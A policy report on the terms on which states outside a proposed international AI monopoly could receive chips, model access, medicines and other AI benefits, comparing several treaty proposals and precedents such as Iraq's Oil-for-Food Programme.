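# Terms of access to AI benefits for states outside an international AI monopoly

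## The proposed monopoly, its benefits and the states left outside

Under a proposed international AI monopoly, governments would let a single international body build the most advanced artificial intelligence and forbid everyone else to try. Supporters hope that a developer without rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and that the governments behind it could share what it produces. No such monopoly exists. Proposals for one describe the body, its security and its members' duties in some detail, but give much less detail about the countries that do not join.

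In this report, the sole developer is the one body that may build advanced AI. The regime is the agreement that creates the sole developer, bans rival development and sets the rules for members. An outside state is any state that is not a member, whatever the reason. The benefits are the things the regime can give or withhold: computer chips, remote computing, the use of AI models, products made with AI, money, and knowledge about safety.

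### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the plainest version of the proposal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but the term commonly means a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computer) over the whole training run. Member states would order cloud-computing companies on their territory to block larger training runs, and would check on one another. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal.

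MAGIC's benefits would go to its signatories. Hausenloy and his co-authors expect the first benefits to be scientific, perhaps a cancer treatment or an advance on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing such information with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. Members would also divide the profits from general-purpose systems, which would come later. The founders would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation take part.

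The only measure the authors specify for outside states is export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, which members would also impose on signatories that break the rules. They do not say whether a country that stays out could buy a medicine the consortium had discovered, or read the paper describing it. This gap is awkward because the low cost of sharing discoveries makes it easy to be generous to members, but also removes cost as a reason for refusing anyone else. If the discoveries are to work as an incentive to join, members must deliberately withhold them from non-members.

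Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, treat "International Monopoly" as one of four arrangements that might govern military AI, and they think it is too early to say which is most feasible. They favor a monopoly mainly because it would reduce the need for inspection. If many states keep the computers needed for advanced AI, someone has to monitor how each state uses them, and great powers have resisted such intrusion before. Nobody would have to sort permitted training runs from forbidden ones inside each country if one international body controlled an essential input (they suggest the supply of advanced chips). They add that a monopoly might also arise unplanned, if economies of scale put one developer so far ahead that even other great powers stop competing.

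The proposed AI monopoly follows a model from the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). In that report, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not stop nations from diverting atomic material to bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so no one would need to establish what the mine was for.

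The committee also wanted nations to enjoy the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" uranium and plutonium, treated to make them harder to use in explosives, for research reactors, medical isotopes and eventually power stations. The committee estimated that a nation that seized the fuel of one such power station might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. Under the committee's scheme, set out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would lease the material under licence and remain its owner. This is an early design for a benefit that the giver can take back, although the committee left open how to withdraw an activity from national hands once new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous. A version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, ended in a Soviet veto at the United Nations, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal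 Report*.

The 1946 committee envisioned a body with a duty to act for all nations, so the problem of an outside state hardly came up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors make a weaker assumption, that all nations would ideally benefit "subject to certain rules". They do not list the rules or say what a state loses by refusing them. They warn that a group of states could capture the body and shut the rest out of its benefits, and they expect countries of the Global South to hesitate to trust richer ones with so much power.

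The third design does give outside states terms of their own. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is a research note labelled as work in progress, with a plain-English draft treaty attached. Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

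A non-member would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably kept to the same limit and had not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. It would then receive:

- a share of the profits
- cheap but restricted access to models through an API (a connection by which customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers)
- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty

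Only members could buy frontier chips. A country not in good standing would get none of the listed benefits and would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's main reason for treating outsiders well is that countries that gain from the arrangement have less reason to steal models, race, or threaten the project.

A two-thirds vote, weighted by ownership, would decide whether an outside state is in good standing. The same majority could reject an applicant willing to pay and obey the rules. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent, for a total of 67 per cent, so the nine founders could decide both matters alone. Neither decision could pass if the United States opposed it. The draft has no clause on how a member could withdraw or be expelled, or on whether people living under a government in bad standing could still get medicines.

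### Which benefits a regime could withhold

"Benefits" covers things that work very differently once shared. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort them by stage of production. Resources are what a developer needs to build AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Access means the use of finished systems, through applications, APIs or models that anyone can download. Financial proceeds are a share of the money, as cash, tax revenue or equity. The report concerns sharing by today's companies and governments, but its categories also apply to a sole developer. A fourth category is needed for the goods and discoveries that AI helps to produce, since MAGIC's designers expect those benefits first.

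| Benefit | Can the regime keep it from one state? | Can the regime take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipment | Yes, by export control | Hardly, once the buyer has the hardware |
| Remote computing | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, at once |
| API key | Yes, with some leakage | Yes, except for work already done with it |
| Downloadable model | Only by never releasing it | No |
| Money | Yes | Future payments only |
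| Vaccine formula | Yes, while it stays secret | No, though the regime can stop selling doses |
| Published result | No | No |

Chips are easy to withhold because a few companies hold critical steps in making them. ASML in the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines, and Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips. Once delivered, chips are hard to control. Built-in controls might one day change this, but Dennis and her co-authors judge that they need substantial further research. With remote computing, the provider can raise, lower or end the allowance at will. A regime that wants to keep its leverage will therefore prefer to rent out computing power, while a recipient that fears this leverage will prefer to own the chips. The fear is reasonable, since Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider could renege and that a country which had planned around the benefit might then be more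 vulnerable than if it had never received it.

The other resources are harder to control. Nobody can take back a training method from engineers who have learned it. But each resource is worth little without the rest. A country with chips but no engineers, or with data but no chips, cannot do much, so the regime may need to withhold only the scarcest resource.

Companies already withhold access country by country. According to the GovAI report, in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela or parts of Ukraine, and Google and Anthropic had similar lists. So the administrative systems for withholding access exist, but users can evade them. The report notes that users could get round regional prices with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and these networks also work to some extent against a regional ban. An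 individual can evade a ban this way more easily than a ministry that wants to run its health service on the model.

People in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and no one can practically recall the copies. A sole developer that releases a downloadable model therefore gives it to every outside state, whatever the treaty's membership rules.

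Money is the easiest benefit to stop providing, but its use is the hardest to control. A recipient can spend a cash transfer on hospitals or on chips for its own effort to develop advanced AI.

Whether a regime could withhold a discovery from outside states depends largely on the form in which it is released. The regime could keep a vaccine's formula secret and sell only doses, which would let it stop shipments to a particular country. If the formula got out, patents and trade pressure would be the only obstacles to an outside state making the vaccine itself. A result published in a scientific journal is available to everyone immediately. To reserve the benefits of its science for members, the sole developer would have to do that science in secret, which is hard to reconcile with the promise by MAGIC's designers that it would work for humanity's benefit.

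### The benefit that reaches everyone

A regime that lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe would lower it for outside states too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes a possible treaty between China and the NATO countries, starts from the premise that dangerous AI development puts all of humanity at risk, including countries that do none of it. It therefore predicts that signatories would press the remaining states to sign.

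Hausenloy and colleagues count greater global safety among the reasons for joining, but members cannot withhold this safety from a country that refused to join. If enough other states join, a small state gets nearly as much of it by staying out. This allows free-riding, which means enjoying the regime's safety or other benefits without bearing its costs. A state able to build dangerous systems is in a different position because its absence weakens the ban.

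Some kinds of security would not extend to every outside state, however. The sovereignty promise in Forethought's draft protects a state against the members themselves, but a country not in good standing would not have it. Such a country could be less safe from its neighbours even if it were safer from an AI accident.

Safety knowledge is even harder to classify. Outside states with their own programmes might use it to make fewer mistakes. But the MAGIC proposal warns that methods for getting the same ability out of smaller, more controllable models could also make the largest existing models much more capable. Under the proposal, the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

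### Five ways of being outside

A rule that makes sense for one outside state may be pointless for another, and the difference lies in why each is outside.

Some states would be unable to meet the entry conditions. MAGIC asks its members to police their cloud companies, a condition that a country with no such companies could easily meet. Forethought asks for a contribution of money, goods or services, which is more likely to be an obstacle for a poor country. Other states could join but would choose not to, because they distrust the body, object to its rules or want to keep their own programme.

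Forethought's draft would let others keep out a state that qualifies and wants to join. It also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to improve the chance that China will take part, although Taiwan could apply later. A state can therefore be left out because of a third country's preferences rather than anything it has done.

The last two kinds are former members. A state that has withdrawn keeps whatever the regime cannot recall, such as delivered chips, trained staff and knowledge of results. A state expelled for a breach may keep the same things, and its breach gives members reason to fear how it will use them. MAGIC's export controls would treat a signatory that breaks the rules the same as a state that never signed.

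Withholding benefits can work as pressure only on a government that has a choice. It might persuade an unwilling state to join, or deter a member from leaving or cheating. It does not help a state that cannot pay, and a state that others keep out is already willing to join. Refusing benefits to either would need a different justification, such as a security risk.

### Where diplomacy stands, and three positions

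Governments in late 2026 are a long way from an international AI monopoly. So far they have set up forums, agreed on principles and passed regional laws. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of one emerging body, contrasts two ideas of membership. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, defines itself by its members' shared democratic values. WAICO requires only that a member be a sovereign state, betting that many governments will find this more attractive. The two bodies differ over who may join, which is a much earlier question than who may build advanced AI.

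Some researchers want a strict treaty without a sole developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft has its own rules for states that do not join.

If a regime came about, its members would have to choose among three broad positions on outside states. Exclusion means outside states receive none of the benefits the regime can withhold. Humanitarian access means people receive benefits that meet basic needs, such as medicines, whether or not their government has joined. Priced access means the regime provides benefits to outside states in exchange for money, acceptance of conditions such as a limit on training, or both. Partial membership, in which a state takes on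 some of the duties and gets some of the benefits, is similar to priced access.

Much of the disagreement concerns the access gap, the difference in value between what a state receives as a member and what it would receive outside. Exclusion makes the gap as wide as the regime can make it. Humanitarian access narrows it for basic needs but can leave it wide for everything else. Under priced access, the gap depends on the terms of sale. Forethought's draft combines priced access for states in good standing with exclusion for the rest.

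## No access: the case for reserving benefits to members

The main argument for keeping AI from outside states is safety, because AI can do harm far from where it is built or used. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chemical or biological agent designed with AI in one country and released in another. Members of a regime therefore have a stake in what every outside state can do with AI, but they have no inspectors there to find out.

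### Chips, models and inspectors

The argument is easiest to follow for AI chips, because the same chips can serve a hospital one month and a forbidden training run the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the MAGIC proposal. By the treaty's figures, a run that large would take little hardware. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do it in two years. If 1,600 chips worked together just as efficiently, they would need about a week. At the same price per chip they would cost $50 million, which most governments could afford. MIRI therefore judges the danger by the number of unmonitored chips rather than by their share of the world's total.

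A finished model can also be dangerous if misused, and running one takes far less computing power than building it. A customer with an API key might ask for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. AI companies already watch for attempts to make biological weapons with their models, but MIRI considers it unclear whether they catch every attempt. A customer could also train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, which would put some of the original's abilities beyond the provider's control. Membership matters because member governments have promised to police their own people, whereas an outside government has not and might itself be the customer.

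Joining also imposes heavy obligations. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a member must put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a means of switching the chips off remotely. It must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's Executive Council. It must forbid its researchers from working on better ways to train general-purpose AI. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing, any training run above 10²² FLOP.

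A government that could buy the same chips without taking on the obligations of membership would have little reason to sign, and existing members might wonder why they accept those obligations. MIRI's notes accordingly describe the right to make and own chips without interference from other states as a "positive incentive" to join.

This last argument, about leverage, applies to anything a government wants badly enough, whereas the other two, about chips and models, apply only to benefits that could do harm.

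### What MIRI's draft would deny to non-parties

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed of the proposals discussed here on what non-parties may not have, but it does not create a sole developer. Its members would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They could keep running existing models and training small ones. MIRI lists a joint international project, citing MAGIC, among the alternatives to a halt, but rejects them all because, it argues, nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. A globally monitored development project appears only later, as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

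The members would therefore have no new discoveries from ever stronger AI to share. Under Article XIII, a member gets no access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Apart from whatever safety the halt brings to everyone, a state that joins mainly gains permission to keep and use AI hardware.

Some AI infrastructure may be acceptable under international supervision, but Article I allows only parties to the agreement to own or operate it. The article denies non-parties this permission "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

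Article VI applies the principle to trade. The coalition's technical body would have to authorise and track every sale or transfer of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its default decision would depend on the buyer. Under a presumption of denial, it would refuse unless someone made a good case for an exception.

| What changes hands | If the recipient is a party | If the recipient is a non-party |
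|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation and tracking |
| Remote use of chips located in a member state | Open, with monitoring | Open by default, with monitoring |

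The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would judge even a member's request for chip-making equipment by the risk that the member might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer. MIRI is particularly worried that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

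The rule on AI chips for outside states has no minimum quantity, so a clinic in one would face a presumption of denial for even a single chip. Inside a member state, anyone may keep chips with a combined power of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. The rules differ because members undertake to watch for people who pool small lots into large clusters, and the coalition could not count on an outside government to do the same. Still, the clinic would be restricted because of a decision its government made.

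The notes to Article VI point out that the restrictions on sales do not, by themselves, stop people in non-party states from renting chips located in member states. Those chips would be in monitored facilities, where the coalition could check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. The notes add that members could, "if need be", also ban non-parties from renting chips through the cloud and from using AI models through APIs, but MIRI does not explain what would create the need. The draft therefore begins with less than full exclusion, even though it authorises force, as a last resort, against outside attempts at superintelligence.

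The halt makes this openness less risky. As of August 2025, MIRI thought it was not obvious that the use of existing models could by itself bring superintelligence much closer. It warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, with more invasive measures. A sole developer would keep building stronger models, so it would be more likely to reach that point. Its members could adopt MIRI's chip rules largely unchanged, but they would have weaker grounds for leaving remote access open.

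Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. These terms would prevent a departing state from keeping hardware it acquired as a member, provided that it cooperated. MIRI acknowledges that it did not readily find terms this strict in earlier treaties.

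The other provision concerns Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose diplomatic position complicates signing a treaty. MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does at its nuclear facilities. If the coalition could accept a non-party under inspection, its safety would depend on the inspections, and a signature would be only the usual way to get them.

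### Withholding chips, or withholding customers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower form of exclusion. An international agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance and help to spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would help enforce the standards. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could be reassessed.

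Development would continue under this plan, inside or outside companies. Belfield also describes an American-led joint project for the largest training runs, but the chip agreement does not depend on it.

The agreement could be narrow and still matter to the states it excludes. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the chips in question make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. The plan would need the active participation of only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An excluded state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips arrive so fast.

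Belfield expects these countries to have a commercial motive as well as a safety one. An outside state might free-ride on other countries' rules by becoming a "compute haven", profiting from lax rules that attract AI companies much as low taxes attract money to a tax haven. Countries that export chips to it would then be supplying a rival that undercuts both their regulations and their industries.

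Belfield acknowledges that denying chips has drawbacks. It encourages smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and attempts to build a domestic chip industry. It may seem to divide the world unfairly into states that are allowed a technology and states that are not, and big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. It could also antagonise China.

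Belfield answers that existing American-led export controls already have these effects. He wrote that smuggling was small in most assessments he knew of, and that self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away. A year later, MIRI described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips, so his point about self-sufficiency may not hold for long. Belfield adds that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the controls of the time did not. The agreement would therefore be more generous than those controls, though not more generous than open trade.

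Trager and colleagues propose putting pressure on outside states through their exports. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries and other territories with their own laws) rather than individual companies, checking whether each had adopted common standards for civilian AI and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified jurisdictions, much as a country can refuse airlines from states with poor safety oversight. They could also restrict exports of specialised chips, but the basic scheme does not require it.

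Under the import ban alone, an uncertified state could still buy members' AI products but would lose customers for its own. That would be a serious threat to a country with a software industry, but it would put little pressure on one that only imports AI. Certification could also require each state to write the ban into its own law after a notice period. Enforcement would then be the default, and states that wanted to stop enforcing the ban would have to organise together to do so.

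Trager and his co-authors pay more attention than MIRI does to states that want to comply but lack the means. The organisation they propose could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it themselves, which would keep the cost of joining low. They also want it, or a separate body, to share safe AI technologies and broaden access to the benefits of AI.

Their report words the import ban in two ways, and the difference would matter under a monopoly. The first version bans goods that contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The second lets certified states admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain has a certificate. Suppose a software firm in an outside state builds an application on a model it rents from the sole developer. The first version would let the firm sell the application to members, because the AI came from an approved source. The second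 would shut the firm out, although it had done nothing dangerous and its government might have no AI programme.

### Which benefits carry the risk

None of these proposals would withhold all benefits. A case for doing so would have to extend the safety argument from chips to the other benefits, where it is weaker.

The case for reserving benefits to members is strongest for chip-making equipment and large shipments of chips, though even here a limited sale might be safe. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did, so chips that could exchange data only slowly would be useful for running models but of little use for training large ones. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell such chips to states that are not allowed ordinary ones. This would work only if a determined government could not remove the limits, and neither Belfield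 nor MIRI thought that controls this secure were ready.

A chip ban may also become less effective over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a job that now takes 16 H100s two years would take them about nine days after four years of progress. MIRI's draft would ban the research that produces such improvements and forbid members to share it with anyone, but non-parties would not be bound by that ban. Denying them chips would slow their research, since researchers need chips for experiments, but the export rules would not stop it. To do more than delay non-parties, the draft relies on intelligence gathering and the threat of stronger action.

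With remote computing, safety is partly an argument against exclusion. A provider that rents out chips in a monitored building can see roughly what the machines are doing, so it can supervise an outside customer more closely than it could a buyer of chips. A ban would make sense if supervision did not work well enough, or if the models that outsiders wanted to run were dangerous in themselves. Without one of those reasons, a ban is a way of putting pressure on a government.

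The risk from API access depends on the model. A system that translates documents or reads X-rays gives little help to someone planning an attack, so a provider could offer it everywhere and reserve its strongest general-purpose model for vetted customers. Some of the people who would misuse that model live in member states. Membership makes it easier to investigate and punish them, which is a reason to be stricter with customers in outside states, but it hardly justifies denying all of those customers access to every model.

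Exclusion comes too late for models that people have already downloaded, and MIRI aims only to prevent large modifications to them.

The safety argument does not apply to a finished medicine. Tablets cannot be used to train a model or write malicious code. A chemist might analyse and copy the drug, but this would reveal nothing about how to build the AI that helped find it. Some cases are harder, such as a vaccine whose research files describe how to make a virus more infectious, but the regime could ship the vaccine without those files.

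MIRI's draft fits this distinction. None of its fifteen articles sets an export rule for finished goods such as medicines. Article VIII encourages research on AI for drug discovery, and Article IV allows the technical body to exempt medical technology from the limit on training. A coalition that considers such systems safe to build would struggle to argue that the drugs they help discover are too dangerous to sell.

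A defender of exclusion could reply that medicines save a government money on treating its people, which it could then spend on its own AI programme. But cheap grain or any other useful import also saves money, so the reply would justify a complete trade embargo. It is also least convincing where the chip ban works, because the government would find it hard to buy hardware with the savings.

The better reply is that withholding medicines gives the regime leverage. Governments care a great deal about medicines, so reserving them for members might persuade some states to accept inspection, which might make everyone safer. MIRI says that economic sanctions may be needed where milder incentives do not bring a state in, although it does not propose withholding medicines. On this view, the danger lies in the state's absence from the regime, and medicine is a bargaining tool. The argument requires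 evidence that governments would join to obtain medicines, and a reason why patients, who may have had no say in their government's decision, should go without treatment in the meantime.

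## Humanitarian access: the case for a minimum that does not depend on membership

The case for humanitarian access starts with patients in outside states, most of whom would have had no part in the decision to stay outside. A child with malaria has not voted, and in many countries neither have the child's parents. Some of their governments would have applied to join and been refused.

Aid agencies have for years made a similar argument about economic sanctions, which they say harm civilians even though they are not meant to, as Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) reports. A defender of exclusion can object that the blame lies with the government that refused to join. That may be true, but the members would still be choosing to withhold medicine they have. The objection is stronger when the goods are expensive, because someone has to pay for them and the patients' innocence does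 not determine who should.

### A right to the benefits of science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) puts a similar right into a binding treaty. Neither text makes the right depend on which other agreements a person's government has signed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) applies the right to AI, warning that it could suffer if computing power, investment and decisions stay concentrated in a few places. ("Global Majority" is a name for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live.)

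It is hard to say who owes what. A person's own government has the main duty. Article 2 of the Covenant also mentions international assistance, but it sets no amount and lets states fulfill the rights gradually, as their resources allow. The United States signed the Covenant but never ratified it. Both documents also protect the material interests of inventors, so a developer may charge for its work.

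The right therefore does not prove that a sole developer must send free medicine abroad, but it does count against blocking a sale or hiding a discovery merely to put pressure on a government. It carries more weight under a monopoly than in an open market, because a regime that forbids rival development stops an outside state from developing technology that might have given its people the same benefits. Having done so, the regime will find it hard to disclaim all responsibility for those people.

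Read literally, the right is very broad, since it covers translation software as much as insulin. In 2020 the UN committee that oversees the Covenant identified a narrower core in its General Comment No. 25, which lists a state's core duties. They include ensuring access to applications of science that are critical to health and to other economic and social rights. This is about as close as existing law comes to a humanitarian minimum.

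### What members get out of it

Members also have selfish reasons to help. In November 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told negotiators that a pathogen that threatens people anywhere can come to threaten people everywhere (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A good diagnostic test in an outside state might catch an outbreak before it crosses a border.

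Insecure software is a shared problem for much the same reason. Attackers take over unprotected computers in one country and use them against hospitals and banks in another. When the WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, Microsoft gave every Windows XP user a patch it had previously reserved for customers who paid for extended support, even though it had stopped supporting XP for the general public three years earlier.

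Self-interest gives members a reason to care about measles and malicious code in outside states, but hardly any reason to care whether a diabetic there gets insulin. The case for helping her has to rest on her need and her lack of any say in the matter.

### What a minimum could contain

One draft treaty already promises benefits to everyone. Under Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the parties would work in good faith towards measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, and not just among themselves. But the article names no goods, quantities or dates, so a party could comply for years without sending anything. A minimum that outside states could rely on would need a list, perhaps something like this:

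| Benefit | What outside states would receive | What the regime could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and vaccines | Doses, or a licence for local factories | The model that found them, and research files on dangerous pathogens |
| Diagnostics | Test kits, and narrow software such as an X-ray reader | The general-purpose model used to build them |
| Disaster warnings | Forecasts of floods, storms and crop failures | The forecasting model and the computers that run it |
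| Security patches | Repairs for widely used software | The AI system that found the flaws |

In each row, the regime gives away a product and keeps the tool that made it. This is roughly the low-risk end of the range, where Dennis and colleagues think donors could start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and applications for health, poverty and other development goals. The infrastructure matters because a clinic can't use an X-ray reader without reliable electricity, a computer and, for many systems, an internet connection.

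A list of finished products also leaves out anything nobody has tried to make. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that AI may be badly designed for the groups who could gain most from it, partly because companies restrict access to their models to stop imitation. It suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop systems for these groups and work with local businesses and governments to find out what they need. A sole developer that answered only to its members might study their illnesses and neglect a parasite found only in outside states. To prevent this, the minimum would have to include some of the developer's research time.

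The regime would have to release security patches to everyone at once, because an attacker can often find a flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the patched one. If members installed a patch on Monday and outside states did not receive it until Friday, the outside states would be in more danger in the meantime than if nobody had found the flaw.

Sharing security patches with non-members has a drawback for members. A hospital and a government AI laboratory may run the same operating system, so a patch that protects the hospital also protects the laboratory. Members might prefer the laboratory's computers to stay vulnerable, particularly under a treaty like MIRI's, which relies on intelligence gathering to discover forbidden work.

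Biology models are harder still. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape people's existing antibodies could help vaccine designers prepare for the next strain. Someone who wanted to make an existing vaccine useless could ask the same question and get the same answer, so filtering out suspicious requests would not help much.

The regime could hardly release such a model for download. It could let approved laboratories query it remotely, which would work as long as the approval was reliable, but a laboratory in an outside state might belong to the government that members are worried about. Or the regime could keep the model to itself, accept virus samples and genetic sequences from outside states, and send back a vaccine. This would be the safest option but probably the least popular, because the outside state's own scientists would learn little and would have to wait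 their turn.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for releasing models, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and risk in context rather than on a general preference for openness. Under such tiers, a model that predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins might be available to all, while access to the escape predictor stayed restricted. Tiers alone would leave open who assigns models to them. If members did it alone, they could reclassify a medical tool as dangerous whenever they had a dispute with the country that wanted it. An outside state would have good reason to ask for published criteria and a panel that included people from outside the regime.

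### Iraq, and aid that passes through a hostile government

The United Nations once ran a very large humanitarian channel into a country whose government it was trying to constrain. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council cut off most of its trade. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil again. Buyers had to pay a price the UN considered fair, and the money went into a UN-controlled account to be spent on food, medicine and other purposes the Council allowed.

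Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies under the Oil-for-Food Programme, and 3,614 companies sold the country $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). The committee, led by Paul Volcker, also credited the programme with reversing a serious and worsening food crisis, according to ReliefWeb's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*.

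The Independent Inquiry Committee also found about $1.8 billion in illicit payments to the Iraqi government. The UN held the money, but Iraq chose the companies, which let it demand kickbacks. A firm that wanted to sell wheat or trucks to Iraq would agree to pay a fee for "after-sales service" or inland transport. It could add the fee to its price, so the UN account in effect paid the bribe. These fees brought in some $1.55 billion, or about 4.5 per cent of the value of the goods, and surcharges on oil added $229 million. The Committee linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers, but cautioned that not all of them necessarily knew. Iraq also handed out the right to buy its oil as a political favour, hoping to turn foreign opinion against the sanctions.

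The objection that aid props up governments that refuse to join has a real precedent in Iraq, whose rulers took money from a relief programme and used the rest of the programme to gain influence. But their main source of illicit money was oil smuggling, which a 2004 CIA investigation cited by the Council on Foreign Relations put at $10.9 billion, against $1.7 billion from kickbacks and surcharges. The smuggling did not depend on the relief programme, and cancelling the programme would have harmed ordinary Iraqis far more than the government.

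An AI minimum could also avoid the feature that Iraq exploited, because the regime would not have to let an outside government sell anything or award contracts. The regime could ship the vaccine itself and publish the patch on the internet. A government could still decide which villages get the vaccine first, or take credit for it, and a healthier population probably makes its position a little easier. That is a reason to send aid through independent agencies where possible, but a weak reason to send none unless withholding medicines would bring the government into the regime.

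The United States and the United Kingdom held up hundreds of contracts with Iraq for goods they suspected of having military as well as civilian uses, according to the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI 2005). In May 2002 the Security Council drew up a list of goods that needed review and let other civilian goods through. A sole developer could use the same procedure for its minimum. Members would then have to argue in advance for listing an item, and could not stop a shipment of test kits just by saying they were still reviewing it.

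### A standing exemption

For decades the Security Council dealt with humanitarian exemptions one sanctions regime at a time. Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022 by 14 votes to none with India abstaining, made the exemption general. Supplying funds, goods or services for humanitarian aid or basic human needs does not breach a UN asset freeze. The American ambassador said when introducing the draft that help should reach people regardless of "who controls their territory", according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022).

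The exemption also covers future UN asset freezes unless the Council decides otherwise. The *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, calls this a landmark shift. An AI regime could put the same default into its founding treaty, so that new restrictions on outside states would not affect the humanitarian minimum unless members openly voted to include it. Aid would then continue even if members imposed restrictions during a dispute without having time to consider the effect on aid.

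The resolution has limits that matter for AI. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) points out that it is not a blanket exemption. It protects only specified humanitarian actors, such as UN agencies and charities that take part in UN response plans, and the United Arab Emirates noted at the time that this might leave out some genuine organisations. It covers asset freezes, whereas an AI regime would rely mainly on export controls. It also does not restrict the sanctions that states impose on their own, which China called the greater danger to aid agencies.

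India abstained, saying that terrorist groups in its region had posed as charities to raise money and recruit. The resolution asks aid providers to make reasonable efforts to keep benefits away from people under sanctions, and the Council at first applied it to the Islamic State and Al-Qaida for only two years. India's worry applies mainly to cash and goods that people can resell, rather than to something like a flood warning, which would be of little use to a recruiter.

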